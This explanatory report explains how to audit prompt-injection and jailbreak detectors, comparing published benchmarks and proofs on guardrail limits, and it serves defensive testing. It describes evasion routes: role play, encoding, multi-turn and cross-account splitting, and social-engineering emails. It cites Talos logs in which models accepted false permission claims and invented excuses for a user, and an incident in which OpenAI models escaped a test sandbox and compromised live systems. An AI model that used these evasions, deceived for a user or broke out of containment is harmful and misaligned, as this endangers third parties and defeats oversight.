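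The supplier's terms may forbid attempts to bypass its safeguards, which the audit requires. The auditor's attacks could also trigger the supplier's abuse monitoring and get the company's account suspended, which would shut down the assistant that customers use. She should get written permission before the first attack.

Suppliers have good reasons for some secrecy. An attacker who can see the score after each attempt knows whether he's getting closer, and OWASP lists hiding such scores as a defence. A public test set would soon end up in training data. When a new attack is spreading, customers are better off getting an update immediately than getting two weeks' notice of it. Suppliers also want to protect their work from competitors, which is understandable but doesn't make customers more secure.

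These are better reasons for keeping details from the public than for keeping them from an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement. A supplier could put scores in a restricted log without including them in replies, for example, and announce an urgent update the day after making it. The company has the most bargaining power before it signs, so it should ask for these terms in the contract:

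| Contract term | What the auditor can do with it | If the supplier refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, thresholds and detector versions in a restricted log | Find near misses and test other thresholds | Use a separate detector to choose which prompts to read |
| Notice of planned updates, and prompt notice after urgent ones | Retest, and separate results from before and after | Send a fixed set of prompts daily |
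| Permission to attack from named accounts on agreed dates | Measure detection without risking suspension | Ask for an independent tester's full report, and list the detector as untested |
| Test results by attack family and language, with false positives at the same threshold | Compare them with her own results | Treat the advertised detection rate as unverified |
| The option to stay on the old version for a limited time | Compare both versions before the switch | Have a plan for turning off risky tools, such as refunds |

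### Reporting the results

A finding should include enough detail for the company to reproduce the problem and understand the consequences, which a general statement such as "The assistant is vulnerable to prompt injection" doesn't provide. For example, the auditor could report that hidden instructions in emailed complaints reached the model in 50 of 50 tests because the software doesn't mark emails as documents, and that in 6 of these tests the summary included another customer's address. The auditor would also record the date, the versions, the settings and the person responsible for the fix.

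Alongside the detection rates, Tehabsim and colleagues recommend naming the data used to set the threshold. If the detector compares prompts with stored examples, they also recommend testing it with several selections of examples, since one selection may perform well by chance.

The report should list what the auditor did not test. The OWASP AI Exchange treats such gaps as findings. For example, if the auditor had no fluent Polish speaker, the report should list Polish as untested so that readers don't assume the English results apply to it. The full text of the successful attacks belongs in a separate document with restricted access, because it gives working instructions for attacking the company.

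After the company fixes a problem, the auditor repeats the original attack and tries new attacks from the same family. The new attacks test whether the fix works more broadly, since a developer can stop the original attack by blocking one phrase. The auditor should also rerun the harmless messages, since a fix can easily raise the false-positive rate.

### When to test again

The company should decide in advance which changes require a new test:

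| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New detector version, training data or threshold | The whole test set, including every attack family |
| New model version or system prompt | End-to-end attacks, because the model may refuse different requests |
| New tool, document source or permission | The route check, plus attacks and harmless inputs for that route |
| New gateway, supplier or software that handles verdicts | The route check, blocking, failure behaviour and alerts |
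| New language, country or group of customers | Harmless messages and attacks from the new traffic |
| Sudden change in the share of messages flagged | The fixed prompts, then a new sample of flagged and unflagged traffic |
| A successful attack, or a newly published attack family | New attacks of that kind, plus the older families |

Companies can automate many of these tests. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* cites Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the password-manager company 1Password, who says that model updates, prompt changes and agent reconfigurations should automatically trigger a set of attacks. Braintrust, which sells software for evaluating AI applications, adds changes to retrieval and tools to the list of triggers. Automatic triggers work only for changes that the company knows about, so it still needs the daily prompts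 to detect a supplier's unannounced updates.

Testing at every release finds problems much sooner than an annual audit. If the parcel company releases a new version every two weeks, an annual test covers one of about 26 versions. A fault that appears at a random time would go unnoticed for six months on average, while a release test could catch it before any customer used the new version.

Developers usually run the release tests themselves, with prompts they know. Over time, they will fix whatever those prompts reveal, and the pass rate will rise faster than security does. Frequent tests also produce more false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of failing through bad luck, a developer who runs 26 a year will see at least one such failure in about three years out of four. Developers who get used to rerunning failed tests until they pass may do the same when the fault is real.

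An annual audit is slower than testing at every release, but the auditor can bring attacks that the developers have never seen, read unflagged traffic and check whether people responded to alerts throughout the year. The parcel company should do both. It can run a few hundred prompts at every release and keep all the results, including the failures. The auditor can check once a year whether those tests ran, whether anyone released a version that had failed, and how well the detector catches new attacks.

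## How well do detectors perform when others test them?

A detector can do much worse in somebody else's test than in its supplier's. Meta reports that the larger Prompt Guard 2 model catches 97.5% of English attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. When Fomin ran the same model on public datasets, it caught 48.5% of the jailbreaks and 37.3% of the indirect injections. Its false-positive rate was lower, at 0.4%, so a stricter threshold may explain part of the gap. The rest probably comes from the choice of attacks.

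### Three cloud platforms in early 2025

Unit 42 finished its comparison of three anonymised cloud platforms before 10 March 2025, so the products have probably changed since. With every filter at its strictest level, the input filters blocked these prompts:

| Platform | Jailbreaks blocked (of 123) | Harmless prompts blocked (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 (53%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| 2 | 112 (91%) | 6 (0.6%) |
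| 3 | 114 (92%) | 131 (13.1%) |

The 95% range for the detection rate is about 87% to 96% for Platform 3 and 85% to 95% for Platform 2, so the test can't show which of the two catches more jailbreaks. But Platform 3 blocked 22 times as many harmless prompts, which is a good reason to prefer Platform 2.

Of Platform 3's 131 false alarms, 95 were maths questions and 25 were requests for code review. The parcel company might get far fewer false alarms because its customers rarely ask maths questions, while a tutoring company could get far more.

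Unit 42 took its jailbreaks from JailbreakBench, a public collection of 300 prompts, and used the 123 that human reviewers had confirmed as successful. The platforms' suppliers may have tuned their filters on the same collection, which would inflate the detection rates. Even so, role play got past the filters fairly often, accounting for 59 of the 71 misses that Unit 42 lists across the three platforms.

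That list doesn't quite match the table. Platform 1 blocked 65 jailbreaks, which leaves 58 misses, but Unit 42 lists only 51. Platform 1's detection rate could therefore be 53% or 59%, both far below the other two platforms' rates.

Unit 42 also tested the output filters with the input filters off. The model itself refused 109 of the 123 jailbreaks and gave harmful replies to the other 14. The output filters caught 9 of those replies on Platform 1, 13 on Platform 2 and 8 on Platform 3, but 14 replies are too few to rank the filters. These results are much better than the two, one and zero blocked replies described earlier because this count leaves out the model's refusals.

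Unit 42's parent company has a commercial interest in the test, and nobody else can repeat it because the platforms are anonymous.

### Thirty-three systems in 2026

The broadest newer comparison is *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), by researchers who don't work for guardrail suppliers. *BELLS-O* tested 33 systems from 17 developers. Some were specialised guardrails, such as Llama Guard 4, and others were general LLMs used as judges, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

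In an earlier version of the benchmark, general LLMs beat commercial guardrails when simply asked whether a request was harmful. By 2026, specialised guardrails had caught up on content moderation. The best systems of both kinds caught 93% to 96% of harmful content, and the typical specialised guardrail was about five times as fast.

General LLMs still led on jailbreaks, with a higher median detection rate on three of four datasets and a lower median false-positive rate. This is a big improvement on GPT-3.5, which did poorly as a judge in NVIDIA's early test. However, the closed frontier models cost 10 to 100 times as much as specialised guardrails. Two dedicated detectors did best on prompt injection.

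These results suggest the parcel company might want different detectors for its website chat and its emailed complaints. But the jailbreaks in the main test set are all attempts to get harmful content, such as help with cyberattacks, so the ranking may be different for jailbreaks aimed at getting an unauthorised refund.

To build that set, Waibl and colleagues took 620 harmful and 100 harmless requests and disguised each one with techniques such as role play, encoding and translation into less common languages, which produced 6,406 prompts. Because harmless requests get the same disguises, a detector can't score well just by recognising a disguise. Some companies would want to flag the disguise anyway. A customer who encodes a question about a parcel may be testing what gets through, so an auditor could reasonably count an alert as correct.

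The 6,406 prompts also contain less information than their number suggests, since they share 720 underlying requests.

Waibl and colleagues object to scoring guardrails with prompts from collections like JailbreakBench, because attackers often tailored those prompts to a particular model. Unit 42's test is open to this objection, but each of its 123 jailbreaks had worked on at least one model. Waibl and colleagues didn't check whether their own jailbreaks worked, so their benchmark can penalize a detector for missing one that would never have succeeded.

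Their criticism of suppliers' benchmarks is easier to accept. They cite an index of 24 guardrails whose publisher sells guardrails and ranks its own at the top of most categories.

### Detectors that recognise the dataset

Any test on public data can overstate the performance of a detector trained on similar data. The AUROC of Fomin's probe fell from 0.996 to 0.912 when he tested it on datasets left out of its training. For probes on three other models, it fell from above 0.99 to between 0.829 and 0.920. He used 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious.

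A detector that relies on recognising which dataset a prompt came from can both miss attacks and flag harmless prompts. For example, it may miss an attack inside an email if all its training emails were harmless. It may also flag a customer who asks the assistant to play a polite butler if all the role-play prompts in its training data were jailbreaks.

Fomin's data makes this shortcut easy to take. With one small dataset merged into a similar one, there are 17 datasets, of which six contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text. A separate classifier identified a prompt's source dataset 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

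That shows the shortcut was available, but not that it caused the whole drop. When Fomin removed 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets, the average AUROC barely changed, perhaps because other features carried the same information. The drop also appeared in datasets that contain both attacks and harmless prompts. On one evenly split dataset, the probe's accuracy was 94.5% after training on part of it and 69.1% after training on none of it. On another mixed dataset, the figures were 97.9% and 96.7%. An auditor therefore can't use an average drop to predict how a detector will perform on her own company's traffic.

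Fomin also compared the probe with two of Meta's detectors. To make the comparison fair, he set the probe's threshold to match each detector's false-positive rate on harmless datasets:

| Share of attacks caught | Prompt Guard 2 (0.4% false positives) | Probe (0.4%) | Llama Guard 3 (3.0% false positives) | Probe (3.0%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 20.4% | 28.9% | 55.6% |
| Indirect injections | 37.3% | 20.5% | 27.4% | 60.4% |
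| Attempts to extract a secret | 100% | 11.5% | 15.2% | 54.1% |
| Plainly harmful requests | 36.7% | 45.8% | 97.4% | 63.9% |

At equal false-positive rates, the probe caught more indirect injections than Llama Guard, but Prompt Guard 2 caught nearly twice as many as the probe at a rate of 0.4%. This contradicts the claim by Fomin, who works for the AI security company Zenity, that the probe leads on indirect attacks at equal false-positive rates. The comparison with Prompt Guard 2 may be slightly unfair to the probe, because Fomin kept each test dataset out of the probe's training but can't know whether Meta trained Prompt Guard 2 on any of them.

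Llama Guard looks for harmful content and, as expected, caught nearly all the plainly harmful requests but few of the jailbreaks. A company that replaced one Meta detector with the other based on an overall score could lose most of the protection it wanted.

The 100% detection rate for secret extraction may be misleading. Every prompt in that set starts with the same system prompt, which tells the model to guard a password whatever instructions it receives. Fomin joined the system prompt and the user's message into one text for Prompt Guard 2, so the detector may have reacted to the defender's wording. The harmless datasets had no prompts with the same opening, so they couldn't test this. Two other detectors that received the prompts in a similar form also caught 100%.

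An LLM judge's results can change just as much with its instructions. Fomin gave one Llama model four instructions for spotting indirect injections. The model caught 11% of the injections with the plainest instruction and 93% when told to act as a security analyst, but its false-positive rate rose from 1.4% to 18.9%. With the analyst instruction, it flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in one dataset, a rate that would leave the parcel company reading nearly every complaint by hand.

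### A different winner in each test

In May 2026, two researchers at the University of Nottingham tested whether one kind of detector would perform best in every setting. For *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, they trained detectors on 694 prompts and ran four tests. They repeated the training with three random selections of prompts and averaged the results.

The simplest detector works from word frequencies. Two others are fine-tuned encoders, DeBERTa and RoBERTa. The team also combined RoBERTa with hand-written rules that look for things like an attempt to override earlier instructions. For comparison, it ran LLM Guard, a security toolkit with a ready-made injection detector, without retraining it. At a false-positive rate of 5%, they caught these shares of the attacks:

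| Test | Word frequencies | DeBERTa | RoBERTa with rules | LLM Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New prompts from the training sources | 62% | 94% | 96% | 27% |
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | 28% | 52% | 59% | 21% |
| Injections and harmless prompts with suspicious words | 54% | 60% | 43% | 0.3% |
| A larger set of ordinary injections | 15% | 29% | 32% | 33% |

LLM Guard came last in three tests and first in the fourth. It caught one of 339 attacks in the third test. A company's decision to buy it might have depended on whether the company had seen the third result or the fourth.

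Which detector ranks first also depends on the metric. Many studies use F1, which combines precision P and detection rate R as 2PR / (P + R). When the Nottingham researchers averaged F1 over attacks and harmless prompts, the word-frequency detector ranked first in the third test. It did poorly on the larger set of injections, so its advantage in the third test probably came from that test's attacks, which use a lot of distinctive vocabulary.

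At a false-positive rate of 1%, DeBERTa caught 74% of attacks from familiar sources, about 34% and 35% in the next two tests, and 10% in the last.

A company would probably get worse results than these at the same false-positive target. The researchers used the test prompts to set each 1% or 5% threshold, but a company has to choose its threshold before the messages arrive. *Beyond AUROC* showed how far the false-positive rate can then drift.

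Some of the figures are also very uncertain. The first test has only 40 harmless prompts, so a 5% false-positive rate means two false alarms. DeBERTa's 60% in the third test is an average of three training runs with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points. A team that trained DeBERTa once could have got an excellent detector or a nearly useless one, depending on which few hundred training prompts it used.

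### Over-defence and the word "ignore"

The harmless prompts in the third test come from NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts that contain words common in attacks. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) introduced the set to measure over-defence, which means flagging harmless text because it contains such words. In one example, a programmer asks whether he can ignore a warning in his code. An injection detector from the company ProtectAI put nearly all its weight on the word "ignore" and classified the question as an attack.

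To find such words, Li and Liu ranked every word by its frequency in a collection of harmless prompts and again in a collection of attacks. For each word w, they calculated:

Δr(w) = R_b(w) − R_m(w)

A word's score is its rank in the harmless collection (R_b) minus its rank in the attacks (R_m). A word that ranks 5,000th in harmless prompts and 50th in attacks scores 4,950, which makes it a candidate. An LLM and three people with security expertise then discarded irrelevant words, leaving 113. The LLM wrote 339 harmless sentences, 113 each with one, two and three of these words, and people checked them all.

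Four open detectors, including ProtectAI's and the first version of Prompt Guard, each wrongly flagged more than 40% of the sentences in NotInject, a set that contains no attacks. Li and Liu call their accuracy of under 60% close to random guessing, but the comparison isn't very helpful because a detector that never flags anything would score 100% on this set. Llama Guard 3 and the commercial detector Lakera Guard did much better on NotInject but missed more attacks than Li and Liu thought acceptable.

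Li and Liu then trained their own detector, InjecGuard, to avoid the problem. After a first round of training, they fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token it flagged revealed a bias. They had an LLM write 1,000 harmless sentences using the flagged tokens and added those sentences to the training data. InjecGuard averaged over 83% accuracy across attacks, ordinary harmless prompts and NotInject.

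The method is clever and needs few resources, but the NotInject test favours it because the same LLM wrote both the extra training sentences and the test sentences, from the same kind of instruction, with one, two or three trigger words in each. Fomin's results are a good reason to doubt that InjecGuard would do as well on hard negatives from other sources.

Later guard models do much better on NotInject, though some still wrongly flag more sentences as the number of trigger words rises. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the Granite guard model wrongly flagged 2 of the 113 sentences with one trigger word and 12 of the 113 with three. Qwen3Guard went from none to 4, and WildGuard from 1 to 3, which could easily be chance. ShieldGemma and the researchers' own model flagged none of the 339 sentences.

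These are mostly guards against harmful content, and a sentence containing the word "ignore" is rarely harmful, so their results don't show that injection detectors have improved as much. A model that raises few false alarms on NotInject may still raise many elsewhere. *TRACE* (2026), a comparison of 18 guard models, found that the ShieldGemma models wrongly flagged safe content far more often than they missed unsafe content.

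NotInject's sentences cover everyday life, programming and creative writing, among other topics, but a company's hard negatives depend on its business. For *CAPTURE* (2025), researchers had an LLM put NotInject's trigger words into harmless prompts for six domains, including films, shares and Python programming. An auditor could do the same for a parcel company, whose customers routinely use words that also appear in attacks when they ask to cancel a delivery.

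### Named products in Dutch

Most of these tests use English and leave out the products a company is likely to buy. At the consultancy ML6, Sendín (2026), in *Inside AI Guardrails*, tested four commercial products on about 80,000 Dutch prompts, of which 63% were harmless. The prompts were modelled on business use and included ambiguous requests as well as injections. The last column below uses his error rates to calculate precision at the parcel company's base rate of 1 attack in 1,000 messages:

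| Product | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision in the test | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 32.7% | 6.9% | 73.7% | 0.5% |
| Azure Content Safety with Prompt Shields | 63.8% | 10.9% | 77.6% | 0.6% |
| Cisco AI Defense | 84.3% | 8.9% | 84.7% | 0.9% |
| Google Cloud Model Armor | 84.6% | 15.5% | 76.3% | 0.5% |

Sendín ranks Cisco first because it has the highest F1. But if 1 message in 1,000 were an attack, more than 99% of the messages Cisco flagged would be harmless, and the parcel company would get about 89,000 false alarms a month. None of the four detectors would be usable for blocking at these settings if the company's customers wrote prompts like Sendín's harmless ones. Customers probably don't write such prompts, since his set includes deliberately difficult cases, but the company would have to check.

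Sendín discloses more about his benchmark than most consultancies do about their tests, but he leaves out the prompts, labelling rules and exact settings. The precision figures are consistent with the other rates and the 63% share of harmless prompts. He used default or nearly default configurations, so AWS's low detection rate may partly reflect a cautious default that a customer could change. His company profile also mentions past collaboration with Cisco.

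His strongest point is that an English moderation filter may treat the Dutch word "hoe", which means "how", as an insult. A company with Dutch customers could discover this in an afternoon, but no English benchmark would reveal it.

### Where the results can't be compared

The studies agree that no detector is best at everything, and that a detector's score on familiar data poorly predicts its score on unfamiliar data. They also agree that false alarms cluster in certain kinds of text, such as maths questions on one cloud platform or sentences with trigger words for the older injection detectors. But it's risky to compare their numbers directly.

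ProtectAI's detector shows why. LLM Guard uses it, so the Nottingham results apply to the same model that Li and Liu tested, and Fomin tested it too:

| Test | Attacks caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fomin, jailbreaks | 73.6% | 4.2% |
| Fomin, indirect injections | 8.0% | 4.2% |
| Nottingham, larger set of ordinary injections | 33.3% | 5% |
| Nottingham, with NotInject as the harmless prompts | 0.3% | 5% |
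| Li and Liu, NotInject only | No attacks in the set | Over 40% |

A supplier could quote the first row in an advertisement, and a competitor the fourth. Both results are real, and their false-positive rates are nearly the same.

Two consultancies also reached opposite conclusions about the same brands. In Wavestone's *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*, AWS's guardrail blocked the most malicious prompts, and Azure's never flagged a legitimate one. In Sendín's test, AWS caught the fewest attacks, and Azure wrongly flagged 10.9% of harmless prompts. Wavestone doesn't name its dataset or say how many prompts it used, so readers can't tell which difference between the tests explains the conflicting results. In Wavestone's test, two tools flagged every prompt and LLM Guard flagged none, which looks more like the result of set-up problems than weak detectors.

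A single brand name can cover several detectors. Llama Guard 3 had a false-positive rate of 3.0% in Fomin's test, and Llama Guard 4 had a rate of 0.1% in a test by Chang and colleagues. Meta may have improved the model, or Chang and colleagues may have used prompts that were easier to recognize as harmless. Finding out would require testing both versions on the same prompts.

Running many detectors in one test solves that problem, but some of them may have been trained on the test prompts. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) tests 15 models together, including its developers' own guard. That guard caught 99.9% of the injections in a Russian set, but its developers disclose that at least 27.1% of the set overlaps with its training data. The overlap can't explain the whole score, because the guard must also have caught nearly all the remaining prompts, though these may closely resemble the ones it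 trained on.

An auditor can still use published tests to decide which detectors to try and which kinds of message to test them on. To choose between two detectors, she needs to run the current version of each on the same messages from her company, with thresholds set so that both have the same false-positive rate.

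## What do detectors miss even when they work as designed?

Engineers can fix many of the misses described so far, for example by lowering a threshold, tagging an emailed complaint as a document, or retraining a detector that does badly in Polish. Other misses would remain, because some attacks look exactly like harmless messages and others are spread across texts that the detector never checks together. A NIST scientist claims to have proved that no set of guardrails can be complete.

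### Vassilev's proof

Vassilev (2025) argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt will defeat them. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the paper in May 2026, and NIST announced it in June, presenting it as a reason to stop treating AI security as a one-off job.

The proof adapts a version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which showed that a finite set of mathematical rules can't prove every true mathematical statement. Vassilev treats guardrails as a "checker", a procedure that accepts a statement only when it gets a proof it can verify. He first assumes that prompts can have any length and that computing power is unlimited. The argument then has five steps:

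1. A policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding harmless text.
2. Pick a large number n. Only finitely many computer programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. For infinitely many forbidden prompts, then, every program that outputs the prompt is longer than n bits.
3. Write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs. When the checker accepts a proof that some prompt x needs a program longer than n bits, the search program outputs x and stops.
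4. The search program is short, because writing down n takes only about log₂ n bits. If n is a million and the rest of the program takes 10,000 bits, the total is about 10,020.
5. If the search ever succeeded, a program of 10,020 bits would have output a prompt that needs more than a million. The search therefore never succeeds, and the checker can't verify the statement for any prompt, although it is true of infinitely many.

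Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but the conclusion doesn't seem to follow. The statement that the checker can't verify is about the length of the programs that output x, not about whether x is an attack, and a detector doesn't need to verify it. The proof even takes x from the set of prompts that the policy blocks. A rule that blocked every message would be useless, but it would let no attack through. The theorem allows such a rule because it doesn't require guardrails to let harmless messages pass, so the claim needs at least that extra condition.

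The theorem's premises don't fit deployed detectors well either. A detector calculates a score rather than proving that a prompt is an attack, so it can flag an attack that nobody could prove to be one, and it can miss an obvious one. Real models also accept only prompts of limited length. Vassilev offers a second version of the theorem for this case, but one branch of its proof deals with a false statement, and failing to verify a false statement isn't a limitation.

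If prompts have a maximum length, a complete list of forbidden prompts exists in principle, and a detector that used it would miss none of them. But no company could compile that list, because there are too many possible prompts to check. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible messages of just 20 tokens. Vassilev likewise notes that no organisation could test every prompt that fits in a modern model.

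His informal argument is more persuasive than the proof. Like David C, he points out that attackers have endless ways to phrase a request, and he adds that many requests are ambiguous. In his example, someone who asks how people break the encryption that banks use could be asking about history, asking for academic reasons or seeking help with a crime. He also cites a large public competition, which, unlike the theorem, is direct evidence about real systems. He writes that attacks on AI agents in the competition had a near-perfect success rate.

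Even if the theorem did everything Vassilev claims, it wouldn't show how hard a successful prompt is to find. A customer might find one in five minutes, or the search might take more computing power than anyone has. An auditor can't derive a detection rate from the proof, and Vassilev points out that it gives attackers no method for finding such a prompt.

### When the filter is weaker than the model

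*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that there are models no prompt filter can protect if the filter runs much faster than the model. Because a filter could stop every harmful prompt by blocking everything, the paper requires filters to accept harmless prompts with high probability. The proof assumes that certain cryptographic puzzles take a minimum amount of time to solve, so the model can work out something about a prompt that the filter doesn't have time to.

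The imbalance is realistic. A company that puts Prompt Guard 2, which has 86 million parameters, in front of a large commercial model relies on a filter that does far less computation than the model it protects. The model in the proof is less realistic, since Ball and colleagues designed it for that purpose and concede that its behaviour may be contrived. They argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have later become real ones, and cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a blockchain platform, that cost more than $60 million.

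The paper concludes that filters outside a model can't make it safe, but its theorem shows only that no such filter works for every possible model. The theorem also doesn't cover detectors that read the model's internals, such as Anthropic's linear probe, though this doesn't guarantee that probes work.

A second theorem applies to output filters, even those that do more computation than the model. It matters only where harm is hard to recognise. A filter can easily detect the parcel company's assistant swearing at a customer. Ball and colleagues give a harder example, a business plan that cuts costs by quietly recommending the exclusion of certain clients.

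### Making attacks cost more than they earn

According to NIST, Vassilev proposes that red teams keep searching for new attacks, developers update the guardrails against the attacks those teams find, and the company limit the damage from successful attacks and recover quickly. He wants finding a new attack to take more resources than attackers have.

A simple inequality shows how the parts fit together. Suppose an attack costs c to find, earns v each time it works, and works k times before the company stops it. The attacker makes a profit only if:

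k × v > c

If finding an attack takes €500 of someone's time and each refund is worth €40, the attacker needs 13 refunds to make a profit. If the company notices after five, the attacker has lost €300. Red teaming raises the cost of finding an attack because it removes the easiest ones to find. Monitoring and fast updates reduce the number of refunds an attacker can collect before being stopped, and a lower refund limit reduces the value of each one. The detector's score affects only part of this calculation, so a company with a mediocre detector can still make attacks unprofitable.

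The calculation changes if the same attack works against other companies that use the same detector. Vassilev warns that once hackers find a weakness in one system, someone usually exploits it elsewhere soon afterwards. If ten companies each stopped the attack after five refunds, they would lose €2,000 in total. The inequality also doesn't account for people who want an embarrassing screenshot and don't care about money.

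Detectors that do well against a fixed set of attacks do worse against attackers who adapt to them. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found this for prompt injection, and Fomin treats it as a separate weakness from poor accuracy on unfamiliar data.

### Intent spread over several messages or accounts

A single-prompt detector scores each message without considering the earlier conversation. In the invented incident at the parcel company, the three messages used to obtain an unauthorised refund scored 0.22, 0.43 and 0.47, all below the threshold of 0.5.

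Combining the scores is a poor fix because it would also block harmless customers. If the company treated the scores as independent probabilities, the chance that at least one message was an attack would be 1 − 0.78 × 0.57 × 0.53, or 76%, and the software would block the conversation. But it would also block a harmless customer who sent 20 messages scoring 0.05 each, because her combined score would be 64%. A detector has to read the messages together to tell these two people apart.

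Attacks spread over several turns are a concern. According to IT Brew's *Cisco shows LLMs get worn down by ‘multi-turn’ prompt attacks* (2025), Cisco found them two to ten times as successful as single-message attacks on models with public parameters. But Cisco tested the models, not detectors in front of them.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) compares LLM monitors that read a whole conversation with monitors that read only the latest message, using harmful tasks split into smaller requests. Reading the whole conversation raised the AUROC for all nine models tested both ways, by between 0.033 and 0.089. For one of Google's Gemma models, it rose from 0.909 to 0.961. The single-message monitors did better than one might expect, perhaps because some of the smaller requests looked suspicious by themselves. The conversations are synthetic, and a monitor with a high AUROC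 can still have a low detection rate at the threshold a company would use.

Reading the whole conversation doesn't help if the attacker starts a new one or splits the attack between accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) tests a monitor designed for such attacks. It stores each request with related earlier ones from other conversations and, in rare cases, sends suspicious transcripts to a second monitor that looks for a coordinated attack. With ten harmless conversations for every attack conversation, the new system caught 81% to 87% of attack campaigns and wrongly flagged 2.35% to 3.09% of the harmless conversations. A standard monitor caught 75% and wrongly flagged 2.72%. The new system also stopped campaigns after fewer harmful messages.

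This is a useful improvement, but at least one campaign in eight still got through. If the parcel company's million monthly prompts came from 250,000 conversations, nearly all harmless, even the lowest of those false-positive rates would mean interrupting almost 6,000 of them. The company would also have to store and compare messages from unrelated customers, which is more intrusive than scoring each message and discarding it. If it deletes messages after 30 days, it can't link all the messages in an attack that takes two months.

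### Instructions in documents, images and audio

Deciding what a detector should flag in incoming documents is harder than fixing one that never scans them, because ordinary documents are full of instructions. A customer emailing a complaint might ask the company to send a replacement to her office and copy in her colleague. An employee might reasonably want the assistant to help with both, so a detector can't treat every instruction in an email as an attack.

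OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real-world injections increasingly resemble social engineering. OpenAI says that classifiers placed between an agent and the outside world don't usually catch fully developed attacks of this kind. The classifier would have to detect a lie, often without the facts that would expose it. In 2025, outside researchers showed that an email about a staff restructuring could mislead ChatGPT by falsely claiming that the assistant had authority to process employees' data. The attack worked in half of the tests.

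OpenAI gives no detection rates for these classifiers, so its claim about what "usually" happens is hard to check. The misuse benchmark offers some indirect support. Injections need not contain harmful content, and guard models built to recognise such content had AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.93 on split-up requests but only 0.80 and 0.63 on injections.

Images and audio add another gap. A text detector can check a voicemail only after other software has transcribed it. If the model processes the recording itself, the detector has scored a different input from the one the model received. A detector that accepts images and audio would close this gap, and companies whose customers upload photos or leave voicemails should look for one. It still couldn't tell that a photo of a crushed box shows somebody else's parcel, because the photo contains no instruction to detect.

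### False claims of permission

Suppose 1,000 customers send the parcel company the same message, saying that a parcel never arrived and an employee has already approved a refund. For 980 of them this is true, and the other 20 are lying. A detector that reads only the message gives all 1,000 the same score, so it flags either everyone or no one, and its detection and false-positive rates on this message are both 100% or both 0%. If it flagged 30% at random, both rates would be about 30%. More training wouldn't help, because the information that distinguishes the two groups is in the company's records, not in the message.

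Attackers do use false claims of this kind. In August 2026, Cisco's threat research group, Talos, published an analysis of prompt logs that people had left behind when using AI tools for hacking, fraud and security research. Most of the time the user claimed to have permission, for example by saying that he owned the equipment or was competing in a security contest, and the model complied. The researchers found no sophisticated encoding or trickery.

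One man ran a bulk email operation that messaged old addresses to find out which still worked. The model objected that the recipients had no relationship with his company and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". When he replied that they had once been users of his service, the model dropped its objection and made up an innocent explanation for why the names of his address lists referred to other companies. Elsewhere in the logs, he had described those lists as separate audiences from other sources.

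Such claims can be true. Talos also found the files of a researcher working on what appeared to be a genuine bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find security flaws. His instructions listed which systems he could and could not test, and the model helped him produce more than 40 findings. A detector that flagged every mention of a bug bounty would have hindered his work and done little to identify people making false claims.

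The Talos analysis is limited evidence about enterprise detectors because it covers the safeguards of AI models and coding tools, not separate classifiers that a company has installed. Its sample includes only people who carelessly left their logs where Talos could collect them, and Talos doesn't say how often the models refused overall. Some models did ask for proof, and one refused to run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation. In other conversations, a short statement that the user owned the site was enough.

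The parcel company can deal with most such claims without judging anyone's honesty. When a customer says that an employee has approved a refund, the software can look for the approval in the refund system instead of relying on the message. If the software can't check a claim, it should pass the claim to a person or respond as if the customer hadn't made it.

### Agents that do harm without a suspicious prompt

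A reviewer who reads only the prompts given to an agent may miss most of what it does. In Talos's collection, the email operator sometimes typed only "u do it" and left the model to inspect the server, write the code and install it. Another user's two sessions contained more than 4,200 tool actions, most of them commands to a computer. He described the work as a security competition, but the targets appeared to be live services, including surveillance cameras whose recordings he obtained without an account.

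Detectors miss even more when attackers split the work between agents. Talos describes a hacking toolkit with more than a dozen specialised agents, none of which received the full objective. Its operators broke into a series of systems, mainly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found little or no sign that the models had resisted.

A model can cause harm without an attacker prompting it. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment during an approved security evaluation and compromised another company's live systems. The models were doing a task their own developer had set, so there was no jailbreak attempt for a detector to find.

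Permissions limit what an agent can do, whatever anyone has told it. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between two developers that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person has. At the parcel company, an assistant reading a stranger's complaint could then look up only what the stranger could, so a hidden instruction to fetch another customer's address would fail. David C adds that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for an LLM.

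Isolation means running the agent where it can't reach other systems, and being able to cut it off. OWASP advises companies to build a way to stop the agent, such as revoking its credentials, into the infrastructure around it, so that stopping it doesn't depend on its cooperation. OpenAI applies a similar principle to data leaving ChatGPT. If the assistant is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, a separate check either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transfer, without needing to establish why the assistant was sending it.

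An action log records what the agent did or tried to do. Suppose an employee asks the parcel company's assistant to summarise a complaint. Her prompt scores 0.02, and the prompt log looks clean. The action log might look like this:

| Step | Action | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read an email | Complaint from an outside address | Allowed |
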